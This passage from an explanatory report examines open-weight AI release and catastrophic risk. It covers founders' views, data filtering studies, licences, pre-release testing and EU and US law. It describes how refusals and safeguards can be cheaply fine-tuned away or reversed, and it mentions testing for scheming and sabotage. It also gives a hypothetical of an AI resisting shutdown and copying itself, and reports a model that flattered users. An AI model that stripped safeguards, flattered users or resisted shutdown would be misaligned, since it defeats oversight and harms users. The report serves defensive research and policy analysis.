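Leahy worried more about accidents than about deliberate misuse. He gave the Open Source Initiative the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. If that is its only goal, it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, even without malice or a wish to live, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. A far more capable system with a goal such as maximising profit might copy itself to other computers for the same reason.

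This fear helps explain how the same person could publish GPT-J and later campaign against more powerful AI. If the greatest danger is an accident with the world's most advanced system, publishing a much weaker one adds little to that danger. Ideas that speed up the most advanced work are more dangerous, which is why Conjecture kept them secret.

His view of what governments could achieve changed much more. "Telling people not to do AI is hopeless," he said in the 2022 podcast, because AI was too profitable and people could not coordinate. He added that stopping it was not desirable either. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Two months later he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

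In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI much more capable than people). As its US director, he told another podcast, Modern CTO, that the safest course might be to ban superintelligence outright. In a July interview he called the problem "political not technical", although in 2022 he had emphasised the technical problem and asked for more researchers to work on it.

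The change is smaller than the quotations suggest, since a ban on superintelligence would leave most AI legal. Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports that Leahy answers his earlier pessimism by arguing that advanced AI depends on visible data centres and a few chip suppliers, which governments could monitor. But those facts were much the same in 2022, so they can't fully explain why he changed his mind.

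New models may partly explain the change. Buteau reports that in 2023 Leahy cited GPT-4's abilities as a reason to think the risk was higher. Conjecture's move from safety research towards products, under pressure from funding and competition, may have contributed too. Someone whose technical plan has failed has a good reason to try politics, and may also come to see politics as more promising.

### Biderman and Gao

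Stella Biderman stayed at EleutherAI and became the institute's executive director. In her written statement to the Senate's forum on AI in late 2023, she called AI safety "a real and pressing issue", but the dangers she described were mostly bias, unreliable models, misinformation and safety products that don't work. She did not discuss extinction or biological weapons.

Biderman objected mainly to trusting companies. She titled one part of the statement "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden" and argued that commercial safety filters were easy to get around and made models look safer than they were. She also argued that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their limits. This supports giving researchers more access, but it doesn't show that the same dangers are any smaller in a public model.

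The people Biderman met probably reinforced her view. Google had built Minerva, a model for mathematics, and not released it. When she told a workshop that EleutherAI was rebuilding it, about a dozen academics came up afterwards to thank her. Mathematicians from over a dozen universities wrote after EleutherAI released its own models. Someone in her position regularly hears from people whose work has been held up because a model is closed. She is much less likely to hear from people harmed by an open model, and she cannot hear from the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

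She asked senators for more public money for computing, but she most wanted them to remember that the law on copyright and AI training needed to be clearer. Uncertainty about copyright was a daily obstacle for an institute that published its training data, but it was also a problem for other researchers, so her request could be in EleutherAI's interest and still be right.

In late 2026, EleutherAI called AI "both highly promising and potentially dangerous" and said the employees of a few profit-making companies should not be the only ones deciding its future. Leahy had similarly objected that July to decisions by "individual private people at companies". But EleutherAI wants independent researchers to be able to study powerful models, while Leahy wants governments to stop companies from building the most powerful ones.

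There is less evidence of what Leo Gao, the third founder, thought about the risk. In the 2021 history, Gao listed alignment among the subjects of the server's "constant lively discussions". Gao, Biderman, Phang and others conceded in the 2022 paper that their research might contribute to catastrophic or existential risks. Neither text includes Gao's own estimate of the danger or identifies the models Gao would have withheld.

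### Evidence or convenience

Leahy and Biderman started with many of the same conversations and models, but each now holds views that suit their job. Each may have chosen work that fitted their own reading of the evidence, come to believe what made their work seem worthwhile, or both.

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate about open models. The suspicion is reasonable, but interests do not predict everyone's position. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the July letter supporting open weights, although they sell mostly closed models. Signing required little of them, however, and neither company had to publish its best model.

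The order of events is more informative than the match between a view and a job:

| When | Leahy's role | His position |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Student | Withheld his copy of GPT-2 |
| 2021 | Co-leader of EleutherAI | Publish some models, but not one of unprecedented size |
| 2022 | Head of Conjecture | Keep models and findings private by default |
| 2023 | Head of Conjecture | Pause training beyond GPT-4 |
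| 2026 | US director of ControlAI | Ban superintelligence |

Leahy had set limits on publication before he founded Conjecture, so that part of his view did not come from the company. He also supported a pause three years before he joined ControlAI. This suggests that he chose jobs to fit his beliefs, at least in those two cases. However, he had less to lose from the pause than the largest companies did, because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

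A better test is whether people say in advance what would change their minds. Beren, whose opinion moved towards open release during 2023, said he would reverse it if open models overtook those of the leading companies, or if someone openly released code for agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet. He also said his view depended on open models staying well behind.

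By December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed one. That gap does not meet Beren's first condition, but it makes the assumption behind it less certain. If open models took the lead and he kept the same opinion without giving a new reason, convenience would become the more likely explanation.

Nobody appears to have systematically studied what members of these groups believe about catastrophic risk. The surveys of BigScience and OpenAssistant contributors, and the interviews by Linåker and colleagues, mainly covered other topics.

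Researchers could usefully ask newcomers how likely they think a catastrophe is and which model they would refuse to publish, then ask them again a year later, including those who had left. If newcomers already held the group's view, recruitment would mostly explain why members share it. If their answers changed while they were members, the group's discussions might be responsible. If individual answers stayed the same but the average among remaining members changed, departures would explain the change.

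Most of EleutherAI's discussions since 2020 are still on a searchable public server, so a researcher could begin without a survey, by comparing what members wrote about risk before and after they changed jobs. BigScience held many of its conversations on a private system, so a researcher would have to ask its members what they remember.

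## What groups do to make published weights less dangerous

A group that worries about catastrophe but wants to publish its model needs safeguards that work when other people run the model on their own computers. Most safeguards AI companies use depend on the company running the model, so they do not work in this case.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Companies train closed models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. They can also replace a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. People were downloading it more than 3 million times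 a month, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies.

A publisher can release its blocking programs along with the weights, but users don't have to run them. Users can also fine-tune away the refusals trained into the model, because refusal training mostly changes when a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place.

Researchers have tried to make this protection last longer, partly by training finished models to lose dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams tested these methods, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of further training. People have already put thousands of models online that were altered specifically to disable their safeguards.

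### Removing knowledge before training

EleutherAI has tried to keep a model from ever learning dangerous knowledge by removing dangerous material from its training text, a method called data filtering. Stella Biderman had the idea for the study, which EleutherAI carried out with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the data in stages:

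1. A language model read about 15,000 scientific papers on biology that could be relevant to weapons and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. A simple program searched the training documents for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92 per cent of the main collection.
3. A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples.
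4. The team discarded the documents that scored above a set threshold.

The classifier is useful because a list of words cannot distinguish a dangerous paper from a news report about an outbreak. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, reports that the list had about 6,000 terms and the collection had more than 400 million documents. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors and added at most 0.83 per cent to the computing needed to train one model.

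The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual rule of thumb, each run took less than half as many operations as training GPT-NeoX-20B. A volunteer group that has enough compute to pre-train a model can therefore filter its data too.

The models differed only in their training data. For the "strong" filter, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. For the "weak" filter, it did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more specialised text.

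| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Risky biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% | n/a |

The filters did little damage to the models' general ability, even though the strong one removed more than 8 per cent of the documents. EleutherAI describes the filtered models' knowledge of risky biology as close to random guessing, which is true of the second row, where the test never shows a model the possible answers side by side. But on the multiple-choice test, the weak filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

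O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned tricks for choosing between answers. On the original test, always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent. The team had removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but some clues may have remained.

The test also substitutes harmless questions for dangerous ones, so that researchers can discuss the results openly. The questions cover biology that experts consider a step towards more dangerous work. A low score is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

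### How long the protection lasted

The team next tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, in about 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. According to the team, filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as the best methods for protecting a finished model.

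One of those other methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it deals with a dangerous subject. This protection stopped working after a little further training, even on harmless Wikipedia articles, so someone adapting a model for an innocent purpose could remove it by accident. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles.

But 305 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs about $50, and write that anyone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That slightly overstates the result, since the filtered models had not fully caught up, but a few more runs would still be cheap.

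O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be harder to get than the processors. The biology test and its collection of papers, along with similar material on other subjects, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would require rarer expertise. EleutherAI therefore calls its models tamper-resistant but does not expect them to withstand unlimited training on good data. It published the text it trained them on but, as a precaution, withheld the documents it had removed.

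Maiwald and colleagues tested the same idea on AI models that work with proteins instead of language. They removed virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, with larger models losing more, but stayed about as good at other tasks. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Restoring the lost ability took at most about $80 of processor time, which for the largest model was less than half a per cent of the computing used to train it. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be far higher to stop a determined person.

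### Information supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. Without the relevant summary, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but when they could read it, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A model that can search the web might find such a document itself. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents.

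At the time, the team thought this limit mattered less than it might seem, because someone who could find the right document could also read it. O'Brien (2026), who led the original work, later decided in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of 2025. He wrote that he already knows how to program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments. A model that can act on a document is more useful than the document alone. He worried that his paper had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies were treating it as a complete solution.

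A commenter on his post gave the example of Moonshot, which had reported filtering data to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The commenter thought the results looked weak. Hacking is a difficult case for data filtering because programmers need much of the same knowledge to defend their software.

A capable enough model might also infer the missing facts from the rest of its knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering became more effective as models grew, but warns that this trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that the filter missed, or from a few examples in a user's request. Tests on models of 7 billion weights can't settle whether much larger models will do this.

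O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, and less well on behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They also tried adding false biology to the training data to confuse the model, but this often raised its scores on the test.

Among volunteer groups, only those that pre-train their own models can filter all the data their models learn from. SpeakLeash and Aya started from weights that companies had published, so their models kept whatever knowledge those weights already contained. But a group that publishes its data has an advantage over most companies, because outsiders can check what the model was trained on. EleutherAI points out that companies mention filtering without explaining how they did it, how much they removed or what effect it had.

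### BigScience's licence

BigScience wrote a responsible-use licence to try to control how people used BLOOM. Jernite and colleagues explain that the group's members first discussed banning commercial use, but found such a ban hard to define and often irrelevant, since a use can be harmful whether or not anyone makes money from it.

The licence that BigScience (2022) attached to BLOOM lets anyone copy, alter and share the model for free but forbids 13 kinds of use. These include exploiting children, harassing people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. None of the 13 mentions weapons, although the first forbids anything illegal.

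The restrictions also apply to models that people make from BLOOM, including fine-tuned versions and separate models trained to imitate its answers. Anyone who shares such a model has to include the same restrictions in its licence and tell its users about them. If a company fine-tuned BLOOM and a hospital trained a smaller model to imitate the company's version, the hospital still could not use its model to interpret a patient's tests.

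The *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* page, which describes a later version of the licence for other kinds of models, uses the word "open" because people can use and share the model freely as long as the restrictions remain. The licence is not open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use.

Some of the restrictions are also very broad. yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, and one user objected to the rule that people must say when a machine has written a text. The rule applies "in any context", so it could cover a single post that someone drafted with BLOOM.

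Enforcement is a bigger problem. The licence requires anyone who shares the model to make the restrictions enforceable, but *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) points out that the same wording in the later version doesn't specify who may enforce them. It might be only the person sharing the model, and not the original developers or the people harmed. BigScience would have had particular difficulty because it never became a legal entity, and it would also have had to find out about the misuse. Its licence reserves a right to restrict use remotely, but that isn't practical for a file on somebody else's computer.

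Meta's experience suggests that rich companies also struggle to enforce their licences. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama for military work, which its licence prohibited. A licence can still influence a hospital or a company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. But it is very unlikely to stop someone willing to commit mass murder, so it does very little to reduce catastrophic risk.

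### Gated access and staged release

A group can also give the weights only to people it has approved. Özcan and colleagues suggest this for powerful models with clear scientific value and compare it to UK Biobank, which shares health data with approved researchers. Somebody has to check the applications, which is dull work that volunteers tend to avoid. A single leak would also make the restriction useless, and each approved researcher makes a leak more likely.

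The group could avoid this by letting researchers use the model on its own servers without downloading it. But then the group would have to pay for the servers, and researchers could not examine the weights as freely.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first. A publisher can also stage the release of a single model by offering it as an online service and publishing the weights months later. GooseAI offered GPT-NeoX-20B this way for a week before EleutherAI published the weights. The purpose was commercial, but a group could use such a period to look for dangerous abilities and give people time to strengthen their defences. The group would need a sponsor willing to run the service and an agreement that let it cancel the release of the weights.

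Researchers have proposed compromises between publishing a model and withholding it, such as publishing most of the model and keeping a few layers on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers. Encrypting a whole model is practical only if it has tens of millions of weights, which is hundreds of times smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B.

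### Testing before release

BigScience's members proposed tests for BLOOM and held an event to put them into a common format. The tests covered how the model worked, how well it did useful tasks and how biased it was. Jernite and colleagues acknowledge that the bias tests could reveal bias but not rule it out. They describe no test of whether BLOOM could help someone build a weapon. Omitting one was reasonable for a 2022 model but would not be for a much stronger one.

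Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did much more before releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists four outside organisations that tested them:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested whether the models could help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
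- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models knew they were being tested.

The company also altered the models to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions, which are closer to what an attacker would have than the published models. The altered versions did not add to what people could already do with other open-weight models, so the company decided that publishing was unlikely to add much risk.

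Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible way to judge a single release, but danger can still build up over many releases. If each new model were 3 per cent more dangerous than the last, every publisher could call the difference small, yet after 20 releases the danger would have grown by 81 per cent. Thinking Machines wrote that matching existing models was not enough by itself, and it also considered whether its models made harmful abilities easier to use. But it chose its own testers, and its post summarises their findings without giving scores. It promised to publish more detailed rules later, including conditions for stopping a release.

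A volunteer group could copy part of this. Altering a small model and testing the result might cost less than $100, by Maiwald and colleagues' figures, and EleutherAI already maintains software for running standard tests. Expert testers and laboratory trials cost far more, as the trial with 153 novices showed. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with EleutherAI on filtering, so a public body might agree to test a group's strongest model.

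### No common standard

Companies with far more money than volunteer groups rarely report using most of these safeguards. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, none of them from a volunteer group. They also listed 16 unsolved technical problems. The table gives an example for each type of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Model families that mention it, out of ten | An unsolved problem |
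|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | Whether it can limit hacking without harming useful programming |
| Training a model to resist tampering | 0 | How to make the protection last |
| Testing altered versions | 1 | Which alterations to test |
| Staged release | 0 | How to keep the withheld part secret |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 | How to mark weights so that the mark survives further training |

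A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and two of the six developers described their choice of data in at most three sentences. The survey's two lead authors also led the filtering study, so they may judge filtering somewhat too favorably, though they still list it among the methods with unsolved problems.

Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish weights. One company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one with little testing. They mention that Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4 might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on a general index of ability. That index does not measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but outsiders had no good way to tell without a shared test.

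They also write that projects such as EleutherAI's GPT models typically lack formal rules for release and a systematic study of possible threats. This fits how EleutherAI worked in 2022. The filtering study, published the following month, showed that the group had begun to study one threat closely, but the group did not specify in it which results should stop a release.

Critics also argue that publishing training data along with weights makes misuse easier, because the data helps people retrain the model. That is a reason to withhold dangerous documents, but not necessarily the rest of the data, which outsiders need to check a filter. EleutherAI's decision to publish the data it kept and withhold what it removed is a good compromise.

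Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be, with no release if it cannot be made safe. They want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting the limits. Until the institutes do, a volunteer group could choose its own tests, limits and judges before it starts training, when its members have invested less in the model and its sponsors can still object to the terms.

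## Who is responsible for a release in law

A government that limits what people may publish needs someone to enforce the limits against. That is easy with a company, which has managers and an address, but EleutherAI was not a legal entity until early 2023, and BigScience never was one. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, addresses this problem in more detail than the testing scheme that the White House drew up in 2026. That scheme was voluntary and, as first reported, left out open-weight models.

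### The provider of a shared model

The Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently do many different tasks. A provider can be a person, a company, a public authority or some "other body" that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Being unincorporated therefore does not by itself exempt a group. Providers can be based anywhere and may offer the model for free.

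The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will apply this definition. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. When a collaboration publishes a model, the provider is "usually the coordinator" but may be the collaboration itself. Officials have to judge each case. A website that hosts somebody else's model is not its provider.

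By this test, Hugging Face would probably be the provider of BLOOM, since it ran BigScience day to day and had the final say. Cohere would be responsible for Aya's models, and BigCode's two sponsors for StarCoder. EleutherAI's institute is now responsible for its own releases. In 2022, though, whoever ran an EleutherAI project was the model's coordinator, so officials might have had to pursue a few unpaid individuals. Responsibility would have fallen on the people who could stop the release, not on everyone who had cleaned some text.

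The duties apply only to someone who supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity", and giving a model away can count. A hobbyist who uploads a model for fun is probably outside the Act. A group with a commercial sponsor is harder to classify, and the Commission gives no example of a non-profit whose sponsor profits from a release. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, was free to download, but CoreWeave had sold access to it for a week beforehand.

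People who alter a published model become providers only if they change it significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. People who can't find out or estimate the original's compute can usually use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold instead. For a model with 7 billion weights, that means further training on about 800 billion tokens. A group like SpeakLeash, which builds on other people's weights, could reach that threshold only with a very large collection of text.

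A threshold of one third of the original compute is reasonable for deciding who has to write documentation, but it is a poor guide to danger, because someone can fine-tune away a model's refusals, or partly undo a data filter, with far less than 1 per cent of that compute. The threshold is only indicative, so officials could still decide that such a change had significantly increased the risk.

### What open models are excused from

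The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, unless the models present "systemic risk". The term covers the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society from the most advanced models, so it includes catastrophic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
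| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The two duties that remain for an open model concern its training data. The European Commission reasons that publishing weights reveals little about what a model was trained on or whether its makers respected copyright. EleutherAI already publishes its training text, so writing a summary would take little extra work.

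A model qualifies for the exemption only if its makers publish the weights, a description of the model's design and instructions for using it. The licence must also let anyone use, alter and share the model, so a research-only licence does not qualify. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable, but some of the broader bans in BLOOM's licence might not be acceptable.

A group also loses the exemption if it charges for access, or if it demands personal data in return and uses the data for anything other than security. It may sell optional support. It could not claim the exemption while a model was available only through its own paid service, as a staged release might require.

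To keep the exemption, a publisher must make the model available to anyone interested, though it may verify who its users are. A group that gave its weights only to approved researchers would probably lose the exemption and have more paperwork than one that gave them to everybody. Some groups might therefore choose full publication even when restricted access would be safer.

### The compute thresholds

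The Commission estimates training compute with the same rule of thumb that researchers use:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. BigScience trained BLOOM's 176 billion weights on about 366 billion tokens, so *C* is 6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹), or about 3.9 × 10²³ operations.

The European Commission will normally treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model presents systemic risk.

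| Model | Training compute | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10²² | 57% | 0.6% |
| Comma (longer run) | 8.4 × 10²² | 84% | 0.8% |
| StarCoder | 9.6 × 10²² | 96% | 1% |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.9 times | 4% |
| Consilience, as planned | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48 times | 48% |

Black and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B was trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, and the figure for the model uses these numbers. The total is about 472 billion tokens, more than the 400 billion given in EleutherAI's own history of the period.

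The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30 per cent of the true figure. GPT-NeoX-20B stays below the first threshold even with an error that large, but Comma and StarCoder are close enough to it that they could be on either side. BLOOM is clearly above it. Only Consilience, from the company Nous Research, would have come close to the second threshold.

Volunteer groups nearly faced a much lower threshold. The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, proposed 10²² operations in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025). All five models in the table exceed that figure. Three months later the Commission raised it tenfold, explaining that its earlier examples had included models that academic groups and research non-profits trained purely for research, which did not represent what the Act was meant to cover.

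The Commission concedes that compute is a crude measure of ability. One model it gives as an example has only 600 million weights, but training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ operations. That puts it above the threshold, while GPT-NeoX-20B, with 33 times as many weights, is below it. Officials can make exceptions in both directions, for a model that is more or less capable than expected from its compute.

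A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. MIRI told the US government in March 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. If that rate held, the compute needed would have halved four times by December 2026. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations in March 2024 would then need about 6 × 10²³, or 1.6 times what BigScience used for BLOOM. A volunteer group with one more large grant of computing time could train it with 6 per cent of the compute that the threshold allows.

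The models of early 2024 were probably not dangerous enough for this to matter much, but the same arithmetic will apply to the best models of 2026 in a few years. MIRI wanted regulators to be able to lower thresholds quickly.

The Act's definition of systemic risk may make this harder, because it depends on whether a model matches "the most advanced models", and the European Commission expects that standard to rise as AI improves. A model could therefore meet the definition in 2026 and no longer meet it in 2029, while remaining just as useful for making a pathogen. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first, preferably before its makers publish the weights.

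### What was in force in December 2026

Makers of new general-purpose models have had to meet these duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million would be more than five years of EleutherAI's budget, though the Commission has to consider the circumstances before it sets a fine.

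For open weights, the duties that apply before release matter more than the power to withdraw a model, because withdrawal does not remove existing copies. A provider must estimate the compute before a large training run starts, and tell the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10²⁵ operations. A volunteer group planning such a run would therefore come to the Commission's attention while the group could still change its plans.

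The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The largest companies have received the most public attention. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents.

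The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel where people who work with AI providers can report suspected violations (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If it accepts reports from volunteers, a member who thought a release was unsafe could report it there as well as raise it on the group's own chat server. This would help only if the model was large enough for the safety duties to apply, and no volunteer group's model has been.

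Makers of models released before August 2025, such as BLOOM, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they don't have to retrain the models where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. Hugging Face is probably the company legally responsible for BLOOM, and Nvidia will own it before that deadline if its purchase of the company closes on schedule.

Other parts of the Act concern uses of AI more than the release of weights. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Neither measure addresses catastrophic risk. The European Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider do not settle who would have to compensate victims, because the Commission leaves liability to other laws.

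### What the groups asked Europe for

The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 would have been much harder on volunteers. EleutherAI and LAION responded that summer with a position paper, together with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* objected to several duties that assumed a permanent organisation with staff:

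- Each developer would need a quality management system, which takes people who know both the law and the technology.
- The draft might have required independent auditors, whom a volunteer project could not afford.
- Developers would have to report energy use, although only the owner of the computers can measure it accurately.
- Someone would have to keep a model's documentation for ten years, even if the group that made it had broken up.

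Most of these objections were good, because a duty that nobody in a group can perform does nothing for safety. The objection about auditors is weaker. The paper argued that outside experts can already examine open models, but they can do so only after publication, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

EleutherAI gave Pythia as its main example of research that the draft would have stopped. It wrote that more than 5,000 variations and partly trained versions would each have needed their own testing and reports. Pythia has 16 models with 154 saved versions each, or 2,464 in total, so the larger figure must include other variants. But even 2,464 sets of reports would have ended the project.

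The final rules solve this problem because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model, including the versions it saves along the way. Pythia would count as 16 models at most, and all fall below 10²³ operations.

The groups also asked for basic duties for every model and stricter ones above a threshold, which is close to what the EU adopted. They were less successful when they asked the EU to state clearly that sharing a model on a public repository does not bring its developers under the Act. The Commission counts a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, so a group still has to rely on the test of commercial activity or stay below the threshold.

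Their broader argument came from open-source software, where legal duties fall on the manufacturer that puts free code into a product. This rule works well for many everyday harms. If a hospital supplier builds a faulty product on BLOOM, regulators can find the supplier, which is better placed than BigScience to test the product. The rule doesn't work for catastrophic misuse, because the person using the model may be a criminal who ignores the law, and the group that published the weights may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the harm.

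### EleutherAI and MIRI in the American consultation

In 2024 the US government asked the public whether it should restrict open weights, and more than 300 people and organisations replied. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI answered that restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit. It argued that open weights give users more control over a model and let them study how it behaves and check its training data for signs that the model is unsafe for their purpose. Open models are also cheaper to run and suit work with private information, such as medical records.

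MIRI thought developers should publish weights only if they could be confident that doing so would not cause significant harm. It argued that a company or group has no right to impose extreme risks on people who have not agreed to them. In its view, governments should be able to stop such a release, and could pay for secure ways for researchers to study powerful models without downloading them.

MIRI and EleutherAI disagreed less about the models of 2024 than this suggests. MIRI thought those models were probably safe and that their value to researchers was a reason to make them more open. It wanted to set a precedent for later systems, while the benefits EleutherAI cited came mostly from models people could already use. MIRI would require a group to show that its model is safe, while EleutherAI's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction.

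MIRI wrote that nobody could know the true limits of a model's abilities. Taken strictly, that standard would rule out publishing almost any powerful model. But MIRI also accepted a more practical test, in which skilled evaluators try hard to get dangerous help from the model and fail. A volunteer group could meet this test if someone else paid for the evaluators.

MIRI's case for deciding early has grown stronger since it estimated that open models were about two years behind the best closed ones. By December 2026 the gap was around three months on headline scores, so a government that waits for a closed model to prove dangerous has much less time to act before an open one matches it.

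### The United States in 2026

By July 2026, speculation was growing that the Trump administration might restrict open models, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026). Microsoft organised an open letter that month, partly to prevent this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing.

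EleutherAI, CoreWeave, Hugging Face and Nous Research signed it. LAION did not, nor did BigScience, which ended in 2022. EleutherAI signed as an institute, so its signature is weak evidence of what its volunteers thought.

The letter acknowledges that altered versions of a published model are hard to trace, but argues that defenders against hacking need models as capable as the attackers'. It doesn't mention biological weapons, although EleutherAI had published its study on filtering out dangerous biology the year before.

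A few days later the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models before release. It followed an executive order of 2 June and focused on cybersecurity. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that the framework would exempt open-weight models, according to three unnamed people who knew the policy. The tests were voluntary, so the exemption did not free volunteer groups from any legal duty.

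Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised the exemption on the grounds that open-weight models arguably pose the greatest risks. The criticism is too broad if it means every open model is more dangerous than the best closed ones, which are more capable. But it is right about the value of testing, because a group that publishes weights can act on a bad test result only before release.

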